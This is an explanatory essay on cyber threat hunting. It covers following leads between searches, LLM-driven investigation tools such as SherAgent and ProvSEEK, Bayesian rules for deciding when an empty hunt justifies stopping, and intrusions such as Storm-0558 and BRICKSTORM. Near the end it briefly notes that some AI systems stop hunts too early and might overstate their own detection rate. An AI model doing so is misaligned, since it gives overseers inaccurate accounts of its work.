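Missing and late records are another cause. For example, a software update might stop 40 of the company's servers from sending task records. In July and August Google added ways to find missing logs, measure delays and rerun detection rules when records arrive late. Automated hunters can also reach limits on the number of searches. In April Google Cloud (2026) raised its limits to as many as 2,000 searches an hour for programs and 1,000 for people using the web interface, and made the error messages clearer. A person will probably notice such a message, but a badly written program may ignore it and record zero results.

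Google's hunting agent guards against part of this problem by marking a hunt "Failed" after a fatal error, such as a search that times out, so that a broken hunt isn't recorded as "Threat Not Found". This doesn't help when a search runs without error on an empty table that should have contained records.

Records may also be missing because of the intruder. Poirot and ThreatRaptor rely on records that nobody has tampered with, and Milajerdi and Gjomemo assume that the company immediately sends these records to a separate, secure server. An intruder with an administrator's password may be able to turn off the recording of new tasks before creating any. The separate server would still have the earlier records, and the hunter could look for machines that suddenly stopped sending records.

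Hunters can catch many of these failures by checking the search before they trust it. One way is to start with no conditions and add them one at a time. If the search returns 100,000 tasks and adding a single condition reduces that to zero, that condition may be wrong. A tool could do this automatically and report how many records it searched alongside every zero result.

The hunter can also test the search by creating a harmless task on a server from another computer, giving it the features that the search looks for, and checking whether it appears in the results. Repeating this on each kind of server would reveal those that do not send records. The hunter should create one more test task with a deployment account. The filtered search will miss it, which shows why those accounts need a separate search.

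## Following a lead from one search to the next

One of the 66 tasks left by the filtered search starts a program from a temporary folder on the company's payroll server at 2:10 every night. It isn't on the calendar of planned changes. To learn whether it has an innocent explanation, the hunter has to use each result to choose the next search.

### Four pivots from one odd task

The task's record names the account that created it, which belongs to the payroll database administrator. She may have set up a job and forgotten to put it in the calendar, so the hunter searches for every other task she created in the past 90 days. If she often runs her own scripts from temporary folders, this task is probably hers too. The search finds 14 tasks, all of which start programs from the usual program folders. She isn't answering her phone, so the hunter keeps investigating.

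The hunter next pivots from the account to the computer it connected from. The login records show that this was a laptop in the sales department. Administrators sometimes log in from other people's machines while fixing them, so the hunter lists every computer the account has connected from and checks whether the laptop's owner requested support that day. The account had previously connected only from the administrator's own desktop, and nobody in sales had asked for help.

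The hunter then lists the programs that ran on the laptop in the hour before the login. Most are ordinary, but one lets someone control the laptop remotely. The company's support staff use software of this kind, so they may have installed it. If they did, the same file should be on hundreds of computers. The hunter searches all 4,000 computers for the file's hash and finds it only on this laptop.

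Finally, the hunter lists the other computers that the program contacted. There are nine, but some of the contacts may be routine, since almost every program on a company laptop uses the same few servers to look up addresses and check passwords. The hunter therefore removes every machine that other laptops in the sales department also contacted that week. Three remain: the payroll server, a server that holds product designs, and an address outside the company that the program connects to every ten minutes. The hunter can now report a likely intrusion to the response team, along with a second server that nobody had suspected.

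Each innocent explanation was plausible when the hunter first considered it. If the hunter had accepted the first one, that the administrator had forgotten the calendar, the search would have ended there.

### Why a fixed plan fails

The hunter could have written the search for odd tasks weeks in advance, but not the search of the sales laptop, because nobody yet knew that the laptop mattered. A plan that fixed every search beforehand would have to cover everything the earlier searches might reveal.

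Suppose each result suggests ten possible next searches. From the odd task, for example, the hunter could have looked up the account, the program the task starts, tasks with the same name on other servers, or other activity on the payroll server that night. A plan that covers every possible search over four rounds needs 10 searches in the first round, 100 in the second, 1,000 in the third and 10,000 in the fourth, or 11,110 in all. A procedure that runs ten searches, picks the best lead and runs ten more from there needs only 40 over the same four rounds.

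| Method | Searches for 4 rounds | Searches for 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plan every possible search in advance | 11,110 | about 11.1 billion |
| Follow the best lead after each round | 40 | 100 |
| Follow the best three leads after each round | 100 | 280 |

The comparison exaggerates how much a planner would have to write. A template such as "Which computers did account ___ connect from?" works for any account, so if the same ten templates serve in every round, the whole plan is ten lines long. But filling in the blanks from the previous result is still a simple form of adaptation. A program that filled in every blank and followed every result would still run 11,110 searches, minus any repeats, which would take about three hours at one search a second. A person who spent two minutes reading each result would need about 370 hours, so the main benefit of choosing leads is having far less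 to read.

Following only the best lead is risky because one wrong choice can lose the trail. If the procedure picks the right lead 80% of the time, it will make four correct choices in a row only about 41% of the time. It can reduce this risk by keeping several leads open, or by going back to an earlier one when the current lead runs out.

### What hunters do between searches

In two studies from the 2024 USENIX Security conference, researchers interviewed hunters about how they work. *Unveiling the Hunter-Gatherers* (Badva, Ramokapane and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 22 hunters in eight countries, most of them at companies that hunt for clients. The interviews lasted 40 to 75 minutes, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes. *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes* (Maxam and Davis, 2024) draws on interviews of about an hour each with 11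 people from the US Department of Homeland Security, whose teams typically spend one to four weeks hunting on another organisation's network. Six of the 11 had worked with one of the researchers, which may have made them more candid but could also have biased their answers. Neither team of researchers watched a hunt, so both studies rely on what hunters say they do.

The hunters in the first study said they move back and forth between searching and checking, and collect more data or invent a new scenario when a result requires it. One said he starts with his own notes and past incidents, then tries public sources, and then enters the suspicious web address into VirusTotal, an online service that checks files and addresses for signs that they are malicious. Another searches for a single identifier, which may turn up on three devices and show how something entered the network. Several ask colleagues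 whether a result looks right.

Most of these hunters start with some kind of plan. Badva and colleagues found that 17 of the 22 work from prepared scenarios and seven from threat intelligence. Six hunt "randomly", on a hunch or out of curiosity, either in addition to planned hunts or instead of them. But a starting plan gives little guidance on what to do with a surprising result, and for that the hunters rely heavily on experience.

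They also described how hard it can be to test an innocent explanation. At one company, hunters noticed someone using PowerShell and asked who it was. They were told that nobody there used it, but in fact a senior administrator did. A hunter at a global firm said that people who trigger an alert on a Sunday may have switched off their phones. Hunters can also mistake suspicious activity for normal activity. One recalled dozens of cases in which he saw nothing wrong until the system's owner looked at the same records and pointed out things that should never happen.

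Maxam and Davis asked more directly about written procedure. Ten of their interviewees drew their team's process, and the researchers combined the drawings into a model with seven stages and 25 activities. One of the two organisations has a detailed checklist. The other has a similarly detailed process but lets team leaders change it, which one interviewee there estimated happens "25 to 50% of the time".

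Four interviewees wanted more detail in the instructions and four wanted less. Newcomers benefit from being told where to begin, for example with connections on unusual ports, the numbered channels that programs use to communicate. A more experienced hunter complained about a checklist item on virtual private networks, which made no sense on a network without one. He would have preferred to be told to look for any remote-access software. A team leader described a mission where the servers storing the data had stopped working properly, so following the checklist only made the results more confusing.

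SANS (2024) found that 51% of organisations had a formally defined hunting method. The share was 46% in SANS (2025) and 37% in 2026. Different people may have answered each year, but the surveys do not suggest that written methods are becoming steadily more common.

The government hunters had automated little of their work, with estimates ranging from nothing to 35%. Their teams study the telemetry for unusual behaviour and, in parallel, work through automatic notices that match known signs of intrusion. Seven of the 11 hunters had found intruders, and none of the examples they gave came from the automatic notices. This is good evidence that such notices miss skilled intruders, but little evidence about machines that pivot, because the automatic system only matched signs and never chose what to search next.

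Much of what hunters do between searches is look things up in notes, old cases or public databases, and software can do that. Facts nobody has written down, such as the senior administrator's use of PowerShell, are harder for software to find, but the human hunters didn't know about that either and had to ask.

### How SherAgent follows a trail

The SherAgent system automates pivoting. *SherAgent* describes how researchers at Zhejiang University, Hofstra University and the internet company Tencent built it, using alerts from the security team of a large internet company. Because the system starts from an alert and looks for how the intruder got in, it investigates rather than hunts. But a hunter who has found an odd task is in nearly the same position as an analyst with an alert, since both have one suspicious event and need to trace its cause. The system works as follows:

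1. A language model reads the suspicious event, decides which program, file or connection to trace, and fills in a prepared query template with the relevant names and times.
2. If the query returns nothing useful, the system widens it in stages. For a missing file, it might drop the file's extension and then search for anything in the same folder.
3. The model reads the results and keeps up to three events that could advance the investigation.
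4. The system adds these events to a tree of everything found so far and labels each one as new, being traced or used. The model then reviews the whole tree and removes branches that have no causal connection to the rest.
5. The model compares the tree with a list of conditions for five ways of getting in, such as a downloaded file or a guessed password. If the evidence meets a condition, the system writes its report. Otherwise it goes back to an unexplored branch, and it records a failure when none remain.

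In one case, SherAgent started from an alert that Python, a program that runs scripts, had contacted a malicious address. It traced what had started Python and found a code editor, which was harmless. It then turned to the command that had started Python, which named a script. Another command showed that the script was a renamed text file. Searching for the text file, with and without its extension, found nothing useful, so SherAgent searched for the folder's name. This search found an archive that had contained the file, and the program that had downloaded the archive. The telemetry had no record of Python running the script, so a tool that followed only recorded links would not have got from Python to the script.

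The main test also focused on missing records. The researchers chose 175 cases in which the intruder's entry point could be found. Of these, 125 had gaps in their records, a far higher share than the 11.4% in the company's ordinary cases. They added 25 cases that nobody could solve from the surviving records, to test whether the system would report failure. They ran each case three times with SherAgent and with the company's earlier tool, which used the same language model but let it largely direct the investigation.

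| Measure | SherAgent | Earlier tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct entry point, 175 solvable cases | 92.2% | 61.1% |
| False successes in 25 unsolvable cases, by run | 3, 2 and 2 | 22, 18 and 17 |
| Cases with the same result in all three runs | 88.5% | 66.5% |
| Average time per case | 185 seconds | 393 seconds |
| Average cost per case | $0.10 | $0.16 |

The researchers picked unsolvable cases on which the earlier tool had already reported a false success, so those cases make it look worse than it is. The difference on the solvable cases is more convincing. DepImpact, an older academic system that follows recorded links without a language model, found the right entry point in all 50 cases with complete records, though usually alongside wrong ones, but in none of the 125 cases with gaps in the records.

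Giving the model less freedom seems to have helped. With four different language models, SherAgent solved 85% to 92% of the cases, while the earlier tool solved 55% to 61%. But SherAgent differs from that tool in several ways, including its templates, its tree and its advice on widening a failed query, so the test can't show which of them mattered. Stronger models may also need less guidance, and *Minos* (2026), which presents another system for tracing attacks backwards, argues that the fixed workflows of existing designs limit how well a model can reason.

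The test also shows why it helps to keep more than one lead. In cases that SherAgent solved, it ranked the right event first 95.4% of the time and always had it in the top three. If errors at each step were independent, the top-ranked event would be right four rounds in a row about 83% of the time. These figures overstate SherAgent's accuracy because they exclude the cases it failed. The researchers found that keeping one event made filtering more accurate but required more queries, while keeping more than three made filtering worse without reducing the number of queries.

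The system has since processed 53,849 real alerts. Staff checked ten cases a day, 980 in total, and judged more than 96% of them successful. The researchers attributed 62% of the errors in the test and live use to records that the company had already deleted, 34% to irrelevant records that hid the right ones, and about 4% to the model's unsupported guesses. In one failure, many temporary files in a folder obscured the archive that SherAgent was looking for. In another, several browser processes could have made a suspicious connection, and SherAgent chose the one closest in time when it should have reported that it couldn't tell which was responsible.

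### Adapting within limits

ProvSEEK, an earlier system, is closer to a hunt because it can start from a threat report instead of an alert. It extracts signs of an attack from reports, plans a series of queries and checks what they return (Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu, 2025, *LLM-driven Provenance Forensics for Threat Investigation and Detection*). If the evidence is incomplete, a follow-up agent proposes more queries. For example, after finding a program that wrote a suspicious file, it might look for the program's network connections. Every file or program in the language model's output must match an actual record, which reduces the risk of fabricated evidence.

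Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu tested ProvSEEK on six public sets of DARPA records and report 22% higher precision and 29% higher recall than the systems they compared it with. On one set, its precision was 77% and its recall 82%, compared with 55% and 58% for a simpler agent. These results need confirmation because the attacks had been public for years, so the language models' training data may have included descriptions of them, and because one entry in the paper's results is still the placeholder "0.xx".

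ProvSEEK caps the number of steps its agents can take, and raises the cap for follow-up searches only when earlier results include a recommendation to look deeper. *HunterAgent* (2026) likewise treats tracing an attack as a search with limited resources, and uses an ordinary program to check the language model's proposals. The system in *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) keeps a running record of the case so that later steps can build on earlier findings. Shahriar and colleagues explain that, in general, the software around an agent's language model supplies its memory and tools and controls when it continues or stops.

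So a hunt needs searches that adapt to earlier results, but a bounded service can provide them. The company could give the service the unusual task on the payroll server as a starting lead, read-only access to 90 days of telemetry and a limit of 100 searches. The service would choose each search based on the last one's results. Whether that already amounts to pursuing a goal is a separate question. When it reached the limit, the service would return its findings and the leads it had not followed. If it got only as far as the remote-control program on the sales laptop, a person or a second run could continue by looking up which computers the program had contacted.

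## Deciding when to stop and what an empty hunt shows

The hunter at the company with 4,000 computers could stop because the searches had uncovered an intruder. If all 66 remaining tasks had turned out to be innocent, the hunter could have closed the hunt or spent a few more days looking for other signs that someone had stolen an administrator's password, and nothing in the telemetry would have shown which was right. Splunk's *SNARE*, a guide to documenting hunts, points out that most hunts don't end in an incident, so hunters usually face this choice.

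### How hunters stop now

The government hunters whom Maxam and Davis interviewed stop hunting when they find an intruder, and the response begins. Otherwise they keep going until their weeks on site run out. *TaHiTI Threat Hunting Methodology* (Van Os, Bakker and colleagues, 2018), a guide by staff of several Dutch banks, recommends setting a time limit and regularly reviewing whether the hunt is worth continuing.

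For *Fuzzy to Clear* (2024), Milani, Starr and colleagues watched four experienced hunters, who were mostly replaying past investigations. The hunters felt pressured when deciding whether to stop. In the researchers' account, a typical session ends when the hunter's shift does or when she feels confident in her findings. The researchers suggest that hunting software could include a timer, a checklist or a measure of how much the hunter has covered.

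A time limit guarantees that the hunt will end, but three days may be too long for one hypothesis and too short for another. A coverage figure can mislead, because a query with a wrong field name can search every record and still have no chance of finding anything. To choose when to stop, the team needs to know how much an empty hunt lowers the chance that an intruder is there.

### Updating after an empty search

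People who search the sea have the same problem. During the Second World War, the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed a theory of search to help the US Navy hunt submarines. Lawrence Stone and others later developed it further and used it to look for wrecks. In Bayesian search theory, searchers give each possible location a probability and revise all the probabilities after every failed search. The more likely a search of a location was to find the object if it was there, the more its failure lowers that location's probability.

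The same reasoning works for intruders. Imagine 1,000 companies like this one, of which 50 have an intruder who is using a stolen administrator account. All the figures here are invented. Each company runs a hunt that would find such an intruder 60% of the time. The hunts find 30 of the 50 intruders and miss 20, and the other 950 companies find nothing because there is nothing to find. That makes 970 empty hunts, and in 20 of them, or 2.1%, an intruder is present. In general, if the chance of an intruder is p and a hunt would find one with probability d, the chance after an empty hunt is:

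p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With p = 5% and d = 60%, this gives the same 2.1%. Two more empty hunts reduce the chance to 0.34% if the hunts are independent, so that each has a 60% chance of finding an intruder the others missed.

When a hunt finds no intruder in one place, it becomes more likely that there is one somewhere else, but also more likely that there is no intruder at all. A failed search for a wreck has only the first effect, because the wreck is certainly somewhere.

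Some security vendors claim too much for an empty hunt. Cisco writes in an e-book that the organisation then knows that the avenue it investigated "is not currently a risk", which treats 2.1% as zero. Dropzone AI suggests telling managers that "our controls held", but a hunt can also come up empty because nobody attacked, which leaves the controls untested, or because it missed an intruder who had got past them.

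Van Os and colleagues are more careful, warning that an attacker may still be present after an empty hunt because the necessary data may be missing or the sign may not have been there at the time. The same caution applies to the verdict "Threat Not Found" from Google's agent, which Google Cloud defines as no evidence detected. But an empty hunt is still evidence that no attacker is present if it had a good chance of finding one. The formula leaves p unchanged only when d is zero.

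### When another hunt is worth its cost

The formula also gives a stopping rule. Another hunt has a p × d chance of finding an intruder, so its expected saving is p × d times the loss that finding the intruder now would prevent. That loss excludes any damage the intruder has already done. The company should hunt again as long as the expected saving exceeds the cost of the hunt.

Suppose that finding the intruder would save $2 million and that each hunt costs $4,000. The first hunt is worth 5% × 60% × $2 million, or $60,000. If it finds nothing, the second is worth about $24,700. After three empty hunts, a fourth is worth about $4,000, which only covers its cost, so the company can reasonably stop.

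This assumes that every intruder leaves traces in the telemetry. Suppose instead that half of possible intruders leave none. This could easily happen. According to Intel 471, the software that monitors individual computers often records only which programs start, not other activity such as their network connections. The hunts would still find 60% of the intruders who leave traces, but none of the others.

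| Hunt | Value if all intruders leave traces | Chance of an intruder if this hunt is also empty | Value if half leave none | Chance of an intruder if this hunt is also empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $60,000 | 2.1% | $30,000 | 3.6% |
| Second | $24,700 | 0.84% | $12,200 | 3.0% |
| Third | $10,000 | 0.34% | $4,900 | 2.7% |
| Fourth | $4,000 | 0.13% | $2,000 | 2.6% |

When half of intruders leave no trace, the chance of an intruder never falls below about 2.6%, however often a company hunts, because 25 of the 1,000 imaginary companies have an intruder that no search of these records can reveal. Under the rule, the company still stops after the third hunt, although the chance of an intruder is then about eight times as high as in the first case, so stopping can be the right decision even when the company isn't safe.

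The company would do better to collect new data. After three empty hunts, a fourth search of the same records is worth about $2,000. If the company could switch on records that expose the other half of intruders, a first search of those would be worth about $30,700, assuming it also had a 60% chance of success. The company could spend more than $26,000 on the new records and still come out ahead. But Daszczyszak and colleagues point out that most evidence of malicious behaviour is short-lived and that defenders must collect it during the intrusion. New records would therefore help only if the intruder is still active or comes back.

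A busy team may have reason to stop before the break-even point. Suppose the company also worries about a different kind of intruder, for whom p is only 1% but d and the potential loss are the same. A first hunt for that intruder is worth $12,000, more than the $10,000 for a third hunt for the stolen administrator account, so the team should switch after two hunts and come back to the third later. The mathematician David Blackwell solved the general version of this problem, in which an object is hidden in one of several boxes. The searcher should always look next in the box with the highest p × d divided by the cost of looking.

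The rule leaves out by-products such as new detection rules, but a company that values these at $1,000 a hunt can subtract that from the cost.

### Where the rule can go wrong

The company has to guess p. If it has run 40 hunts of this kind and found one intruder, and thinks each hunt had a 60% chance of finding an intruder who was there, it might start from about 4%. But one discovery is very little to go on. Guesses can also look more precise than they are. Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, propose a program that uses a similar rule to decide when to cut off part of a network. It updates the chance of an attack as alerts arrive, and acts when the expected loss exceeds the cost of the cutoff. One of its inputs is a 73.9% chance that an attack will succeed. They got this figure by dividing a standard score for how easy a weakness is to exploit by the highest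 possible score, but that ratio doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

The rule is not very sensitive to p. With the other figures unchanged, two hunts are worth their cost if p is 1%, and five are if p is 20%. So a twentyfold difference in the estimated chance of an intruder changes the number of worthwhile hunts by three, which cost $12,000 in total.

Mistakes about d are more serious. Overestimating it makes a team stop too soon and feel too confident in the result. Suppose the team believes d is 60% when it is really 20%. After three empty hunts it stops, thinking the chance of an intruder is 0.34%, when it is actually 2.6%. If the team had known the true value of d, the rule would have justified eight hunts.

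Even if the team knows d for each hunt, the hunts may not be independent. The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how much this can matter. Two ships spent a month listening for the acoustic beacons on the plane's two flight recorders and heard nothing. French investigators later asked a team of analysts to work out where the wreck might be, and *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes their method. The analysts estimated that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash and that a ship passing close enough had a 90% chance of hearing a working one. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 92%. If they were so close together that they would survive or fail together, it was only 72%. The analysts used a weighted average of 77%.

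Both beacons had probably failed, and the wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. The analysts doubted the beacons, so they also drew a map that assumed neither had worked, and this map gave a high probability to the area where the wreck was. Searchers found it in April 2011, after a week with different equipment. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, notes that the searchers would have missed it if they had assumed that an area already searched must be empty. He adds that a Bayesian analysis accounts only for the uncertainties that people choose to include.

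Three hunts can share a fault, just as two beacons can. If all three rely on the same faulty parser, they may all miss the same intruder. Hunters can allow for this by assigning a probability to such a fault, as Stone and colleagues did when a search puzzlingly failed to spot any floating debris for almost six days. They assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. If the company assumes even a 20% chance that one fault ruined all three hunts, the chance of an intruder afterwards is about 1.3%, instead of 0.34%. To reduce the risk of a shared fault, it could use different telemetry for the second hunt, such as network records instead of the servers' own logs.

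Intruders also differ from wrecks in that they can hide from searches they expect. One hunter whom Milani and colleagues observed said that attackers create a lot of noise to conceal what they are doing, which makes scores for unusual activity less useful. An intruder who learns that the company hunts for scheduled tasks can find another way to restart a malicious program. The value of d for the next such hunt then falls towards zero, even if the hunt worked well in every earlier test. The company therefore has good reason to vary its hunts and to keep the plans where a stolen administrator account cannot open them.

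### Measuring d with planted attacks

Teams learn little about d from real hunts because they rarely find out what they missed. Maxam and Davis found that government hunters struggle to measure their own effectiveness because they lack feedback, and the hunters' teams may never return to a network they have searched.

The US Coast Guard has tables that estimate how likely an aircraft is to spot a four-man raft, given the aircraft's speed and height, the visibility and the state of the sea. Stone and colleagues used these tables for the plane's floating galley, which was about the same size as a raft. Threat hunters generally have no such tables, so they have to make their own estimates by planting simulated attacks.

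The company could ask friendly attackers to create tasks on ten servers with an administrator account, using a different method on each, without telling the hunters where or when. The hunters then hunt as usual, and someone outside the team counts how many of the ten they find. This is a harder test than checking whether a search returns one harmless task created for the purpose, because the hunters must also recognise the activity as an attack. Daszczyszak and colleagues recommend that hunters work with people who imitate attackers to test and refine their searches, and van Os and colleagues consider such exercises an effective way to find out how well an organisation detects determined attackers.

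If the hunters find six of the ten attacks, the best estimate of d is 60%, but with so small a sample the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. After three empty hunts, the chance of an intruder would be 1.7% if d is 31% and 0.03% if d is 83%. If they found 60 out of 100, the range for d would narrow to between 50% and 69%. Software could plant 100 attacks with little effort, but 100 copies of the same attack would measure only how well the team finds that one.

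An average detection rate can also mislead. Suppose the hunters find nine out of ten attacks that use an ordinary administrator account, and none of ten that use the software-deployment accounts that their search filters out. The average is 45%. At that rate, three empty hunts would leave a 0.87% chance of an intruder. But if half of real intruders use a deployment account, the chance is about 2.6%, because repeating the hunt never finds those intruders. The team should therefore record a separate result for each kind of attack.

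Small differences in d matter most when d is high. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) mathematically models the use of decoy systems to catch malicious employees. In one comparison, the chance of missing such an employee falls from 4.15% to 0.15%. Detection rises by only four percentage points, but the number of missed employees falls by a factor of about 28. Ten planted attacks are far too few to tell these two levels apart, since a team would probably find all or nearly all of them in both cases.

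Planted attacks probably make d look higher than it is. Friendly attackers tend to use methods they have read about, and they have less at stake than a real intruder if someone notices them. Stone and colleagues knew from earlier searches that estimates based on manufacturers' specifications and operators' opinions tend to be optimistic, so they never assumed a sensor had more than a 90% chance of success. A hunting team could set a similar limit on d.

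### Reporting an empty hunt

A report of an empty hunt should let readers judge how much the result is worth. One of the government hunters described final reports that return to each hypothesis and explain what the team tried, investigated and concluded. Splunk's *Key Threat Hunting Deliverables with PEAK* adds that hunters should report any gaps they find in data, tools or staffing to the people who can fix them.

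Hunters are less good at recording why they dismissed something. The hunters Milani and colleagues observed added notes only to events that might be critical, not to those they judged harmless. If they misjudged an event, nobody can find the mistake later without repeating the work.

For the hunt for scheduled tasks, an honest report might contain the following:

- **Question:** whether anyone used a stolen administrator account to create tasks on the company's servers from another computer in the past 90 days.
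- **Coverage:** 380 of the 400 servers sent records throughout, and 20 sent none.
- **Searches:** the exact queries, including the filter for deployment accounts and the separate search of those accounts.
- **Results:** 66 tasks that needed checking, with the innocent explanation for each and the name of the person who confirmed it.
- **Test:** the hunters found six of ten planted attacks, with a description of the four they missed.
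- **Conclusion:** an earlier hunt for the same intruder, using network records, also found nothing. If the chance of such an intruder on the 380 servers was 5% before the two hunts, it is now about 0.8%, provided that the hunts were independent and each had a 60% chance of success.
- **Not examined:** the 20 silent servers, and intruders who log in directly or only read email.
- **Reason for stopping:** a first hunt for a different kind of intruder is now worth more than a third hunt for this one.

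A manager who disagrees with the 5% can work out a new conclusion, which would be impossible if the report said only "nothing found". The four missed attacks may be the most useful part, because they show the team which search to improve.

A bounded service could produce most of this report and apply the stopping rule. The company would give it p, d, the potential loss and the cost of a hunt, and after each empty hunt the service would calculate whether another was worth running. The company's figures would determine when to stop, so the service would need no aim of its own. People would still have to judge how likely an intruder is, how much damage one could do and which kinds of intruder the planted attacks should imitate. The company should also measure d itself rather than rely on the service's estimate. Some AI systems already stop too early, and if one overestimated its own d, the stopping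 rule would seem to justify this.

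## Keeping up hunts over months against an intruder who adapts

The result of an empty hunt goes out of date because new intruders can arrive. After three empty hunts for a stolen administrator account, the company with 4,000 computers could put the chance of such an intruder at 0.34%, and a fourth hunt would barely have covered its cost. If there is a 0.5% chance each month that someone steals such an account, the chance of an intruder is about 0.84% a month later, and a hunt is worth about $10,000 again. The company therefore has to keep hunting as long as it has something worth stealing.

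### The programme as a procedure

A hunting programme can run on a list, a calendar and a set of records. The list holds hypotheses waiting for a hunt, including old ones due for another. Once a month the team updates its estimates, works out what each hunt is worth, and puts the most valuable hunts on the calendar. After each hunt, the hunter files a report, returns the hypothesis to the list with a new probability, adds any hypotheses the hunt suggested, and decides whether the search should become a detection rule.

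The company's list might look like this, if finding any of these intruders would save $2 million. (The figures are again invented.)

| Hypothesis | Chance of such an intruder | Chance that a hunt would find one | Value of a hunt | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is using a former supplier's forgotten account | 1% | 60% | $12,000 | First week |
| Someone is creating tasks with a stolen administrator account | 0.84% | 60% | $10,100 | Second week |
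| Someone is hiding stolen designs in ordinary web traffic | 1.5% | 20% | $6,000 | Third week |
| Someone has put a malicious program on the firewall | 2% | 0% | $0 | Collect records first |

The last intruder is the most likely of the four, but a hunt for it has no value because the firewall sends no records. A program that only sorted hunts by value would always leave this hypothesis at the bottom, so the team also needs a list of telemetry to start collecting.

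A bounded service could do the monthly sorting. It would read the files, propose a calendar and stop, and the next month a fresh copy could start from the same files. Only the information has to last from month to month, and documents can hold most of it.

Knowledge that staff haven't written down is lost when they leave. Suppose the hunter who wrote the search for scheduled tasks resigns. The saved query excludes the software-deployment accounts, but nobody recorded that those accounts need a separate search. The new hunter runs the query every month, finds nothing, and never checks the accounts an intruder would most like to have. The company has also lost someone who knew which administrator creates a task by hand every quarter and whom to phone about it. A team can find out how much of the programme depends on unwritten knowledge by asking a colleague to run next month's hunts from the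 records alone.

Many programmes would probably do badly on that test, since most don't follow a formal method. *Data Overtakes Skills as Top Threat Hunting Challenge, SANS Study Find* (Muncaster, 2026) describes SANS's 2026 survey of 500 security practitioners and leaders in North America, Europe, Latin America and Asia. Over 80% said they had been hunting for at least two years, but 45% named a lack of skilled staff as a barrier, down from 61% a year earlier.

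Pogorelec reports that only 40% of programmes formally measure whether their hunts work, down from 64% in 2024. Without measurements, a team has little basis for the probabilities in its list. The share of respondents who said hunting had improved their security by half or more also fell, from 47% in 2022 to 11%. These are people's own judgements, so the fall could mean that hunting achieves less, that respondents have become stricter, or that teams which stopped measuring stopped noticing results. Lemon, who wrote the survey, leans towards the last explanation.

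### Turning a hunt into a rule

Before turning a search into a detection rule, the team can run it on old records to see how many alerts it would have raised. The first version of the search for scheduled tasks returned about 1,000 harmless events in 90 days, or 11 a day, and analysts would soon ignore a rule that raised so many false alerts. The filtered version returned 50, or about four a week, which is tolerable.

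But false alerts add up as the team adds rules. If the team completes 40 hunts a year and each produces a rule like this, analysts will be getting about 160 false alerts a week by the end of the year. At ten minutes each, those would take about 27 hours a week. Every rule therefore needs an owner and a review date, and the team should tighten or delete rules that aren't useful enough to justify the time they take. A program can also repeat the harmless test task every month to check that the rule still works.

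In 2023, a rule that a security team had written for its own systems exposed an espionage operation. Storm-0558, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government, had got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. The group had stolen a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge tokens, which show a mail service that a user has logged in, so it could read mail without knowing anyone's password.

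*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, describes how the State Department discovered the group. The department's security team had dealt with unusual mailbox access for three years. It had listed the applications that opened mailboxes on its systems and written its own rules to flag unusual activity. On 16 June 2023, one of these rules, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, so the team rated the matter moderate. It investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft had not detected the theft of its key.

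The people who wrote the rule did not need to foresee a stolen signing key, because the rule described normal access to mailboxes instead of a particular attack. They had done the difficult thinking in advance and turned it into a check that software could repeat indefinitely. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, already had hunters at the department on a routine engagement, but the department's own monitoring found the intrusion. That monitoring still depended on an analyst taking a moderate alert seriously.

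The rule also depended on a log that came only with a more expensive Microsoft licence, which few if any other victims had. The Commerce Department did not have the log, and when Microsoft told it about the intrusion, a week after the State Department's discovery, Microsoft had no earlier log data to supply because it had never collected any. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, few organisations that had the log examined it in detail. The case is good evidence that a stored check can catch a skilled intruder using a new method, but it can't show how often such checks succeed, since the board investigated it only because someone had noticed the intrusion.

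### How long intruders stay

The best-known figures on dwell time come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant investigations in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for espionage, and also 122 days for North Koreans who had got jobs as remote IT workers. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024, and learned of the intrusion from outsiders in the rest.

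These figures cover only Mandiant's clients and leave out intruders nobody has found. The 52% also includes intruders who set off an alert, so it is not a success rate for hunting. The rise in dwell time is hard to interpret too, because a hunter who finally discovers an intruder after 400 days raises the average. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to long intrusions on devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, which usually lack standard telemetry.

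Regular hunting is more likely to catch an intruder who stays longer. Suppose the company runs the same hunt every 30 days, with a 60% chance of finding an intruder who is there. An intruder who needs only 14 days to finish has a 47% chance of being there on a hunting day, so the company has about a 28% chance of finding them in time. An intruder who stays 122 days faces at least four hunts and has less than a 3% chance of escaping them all, if the hunts are independent. Some criminals move so quickly that only automatic detection could respond in time. Kutscher reports that the median time between one group's break-in and its hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

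Slow intruders can still escape repeated hunts by staying where the hunters have no records. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Mandiant had been investigating since March 2025 at US law firms, technology companies and other businesses. The suspected Chinese intruders installed BRICKSTORM, a program that let them back in, on network appliances and on the servers that manage virtual machines. Standard monitoring software does not run on many of these devices. The intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days.

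The BRICKSTORM intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. In many cases that was longer than the victim had kept its logs, so investigators couldn't find out how the intruders had got in. A company that keeps logs for 90 days would have lost the records of the first 303 days of an average intrusion. Some evidence lasts longer. In several cases the intruders had already removed the BRICKSTORM backdoor, but investigators found it in old backups. Windows servers also keep a separate record of logins that often goes back much further than the ordinary logs.

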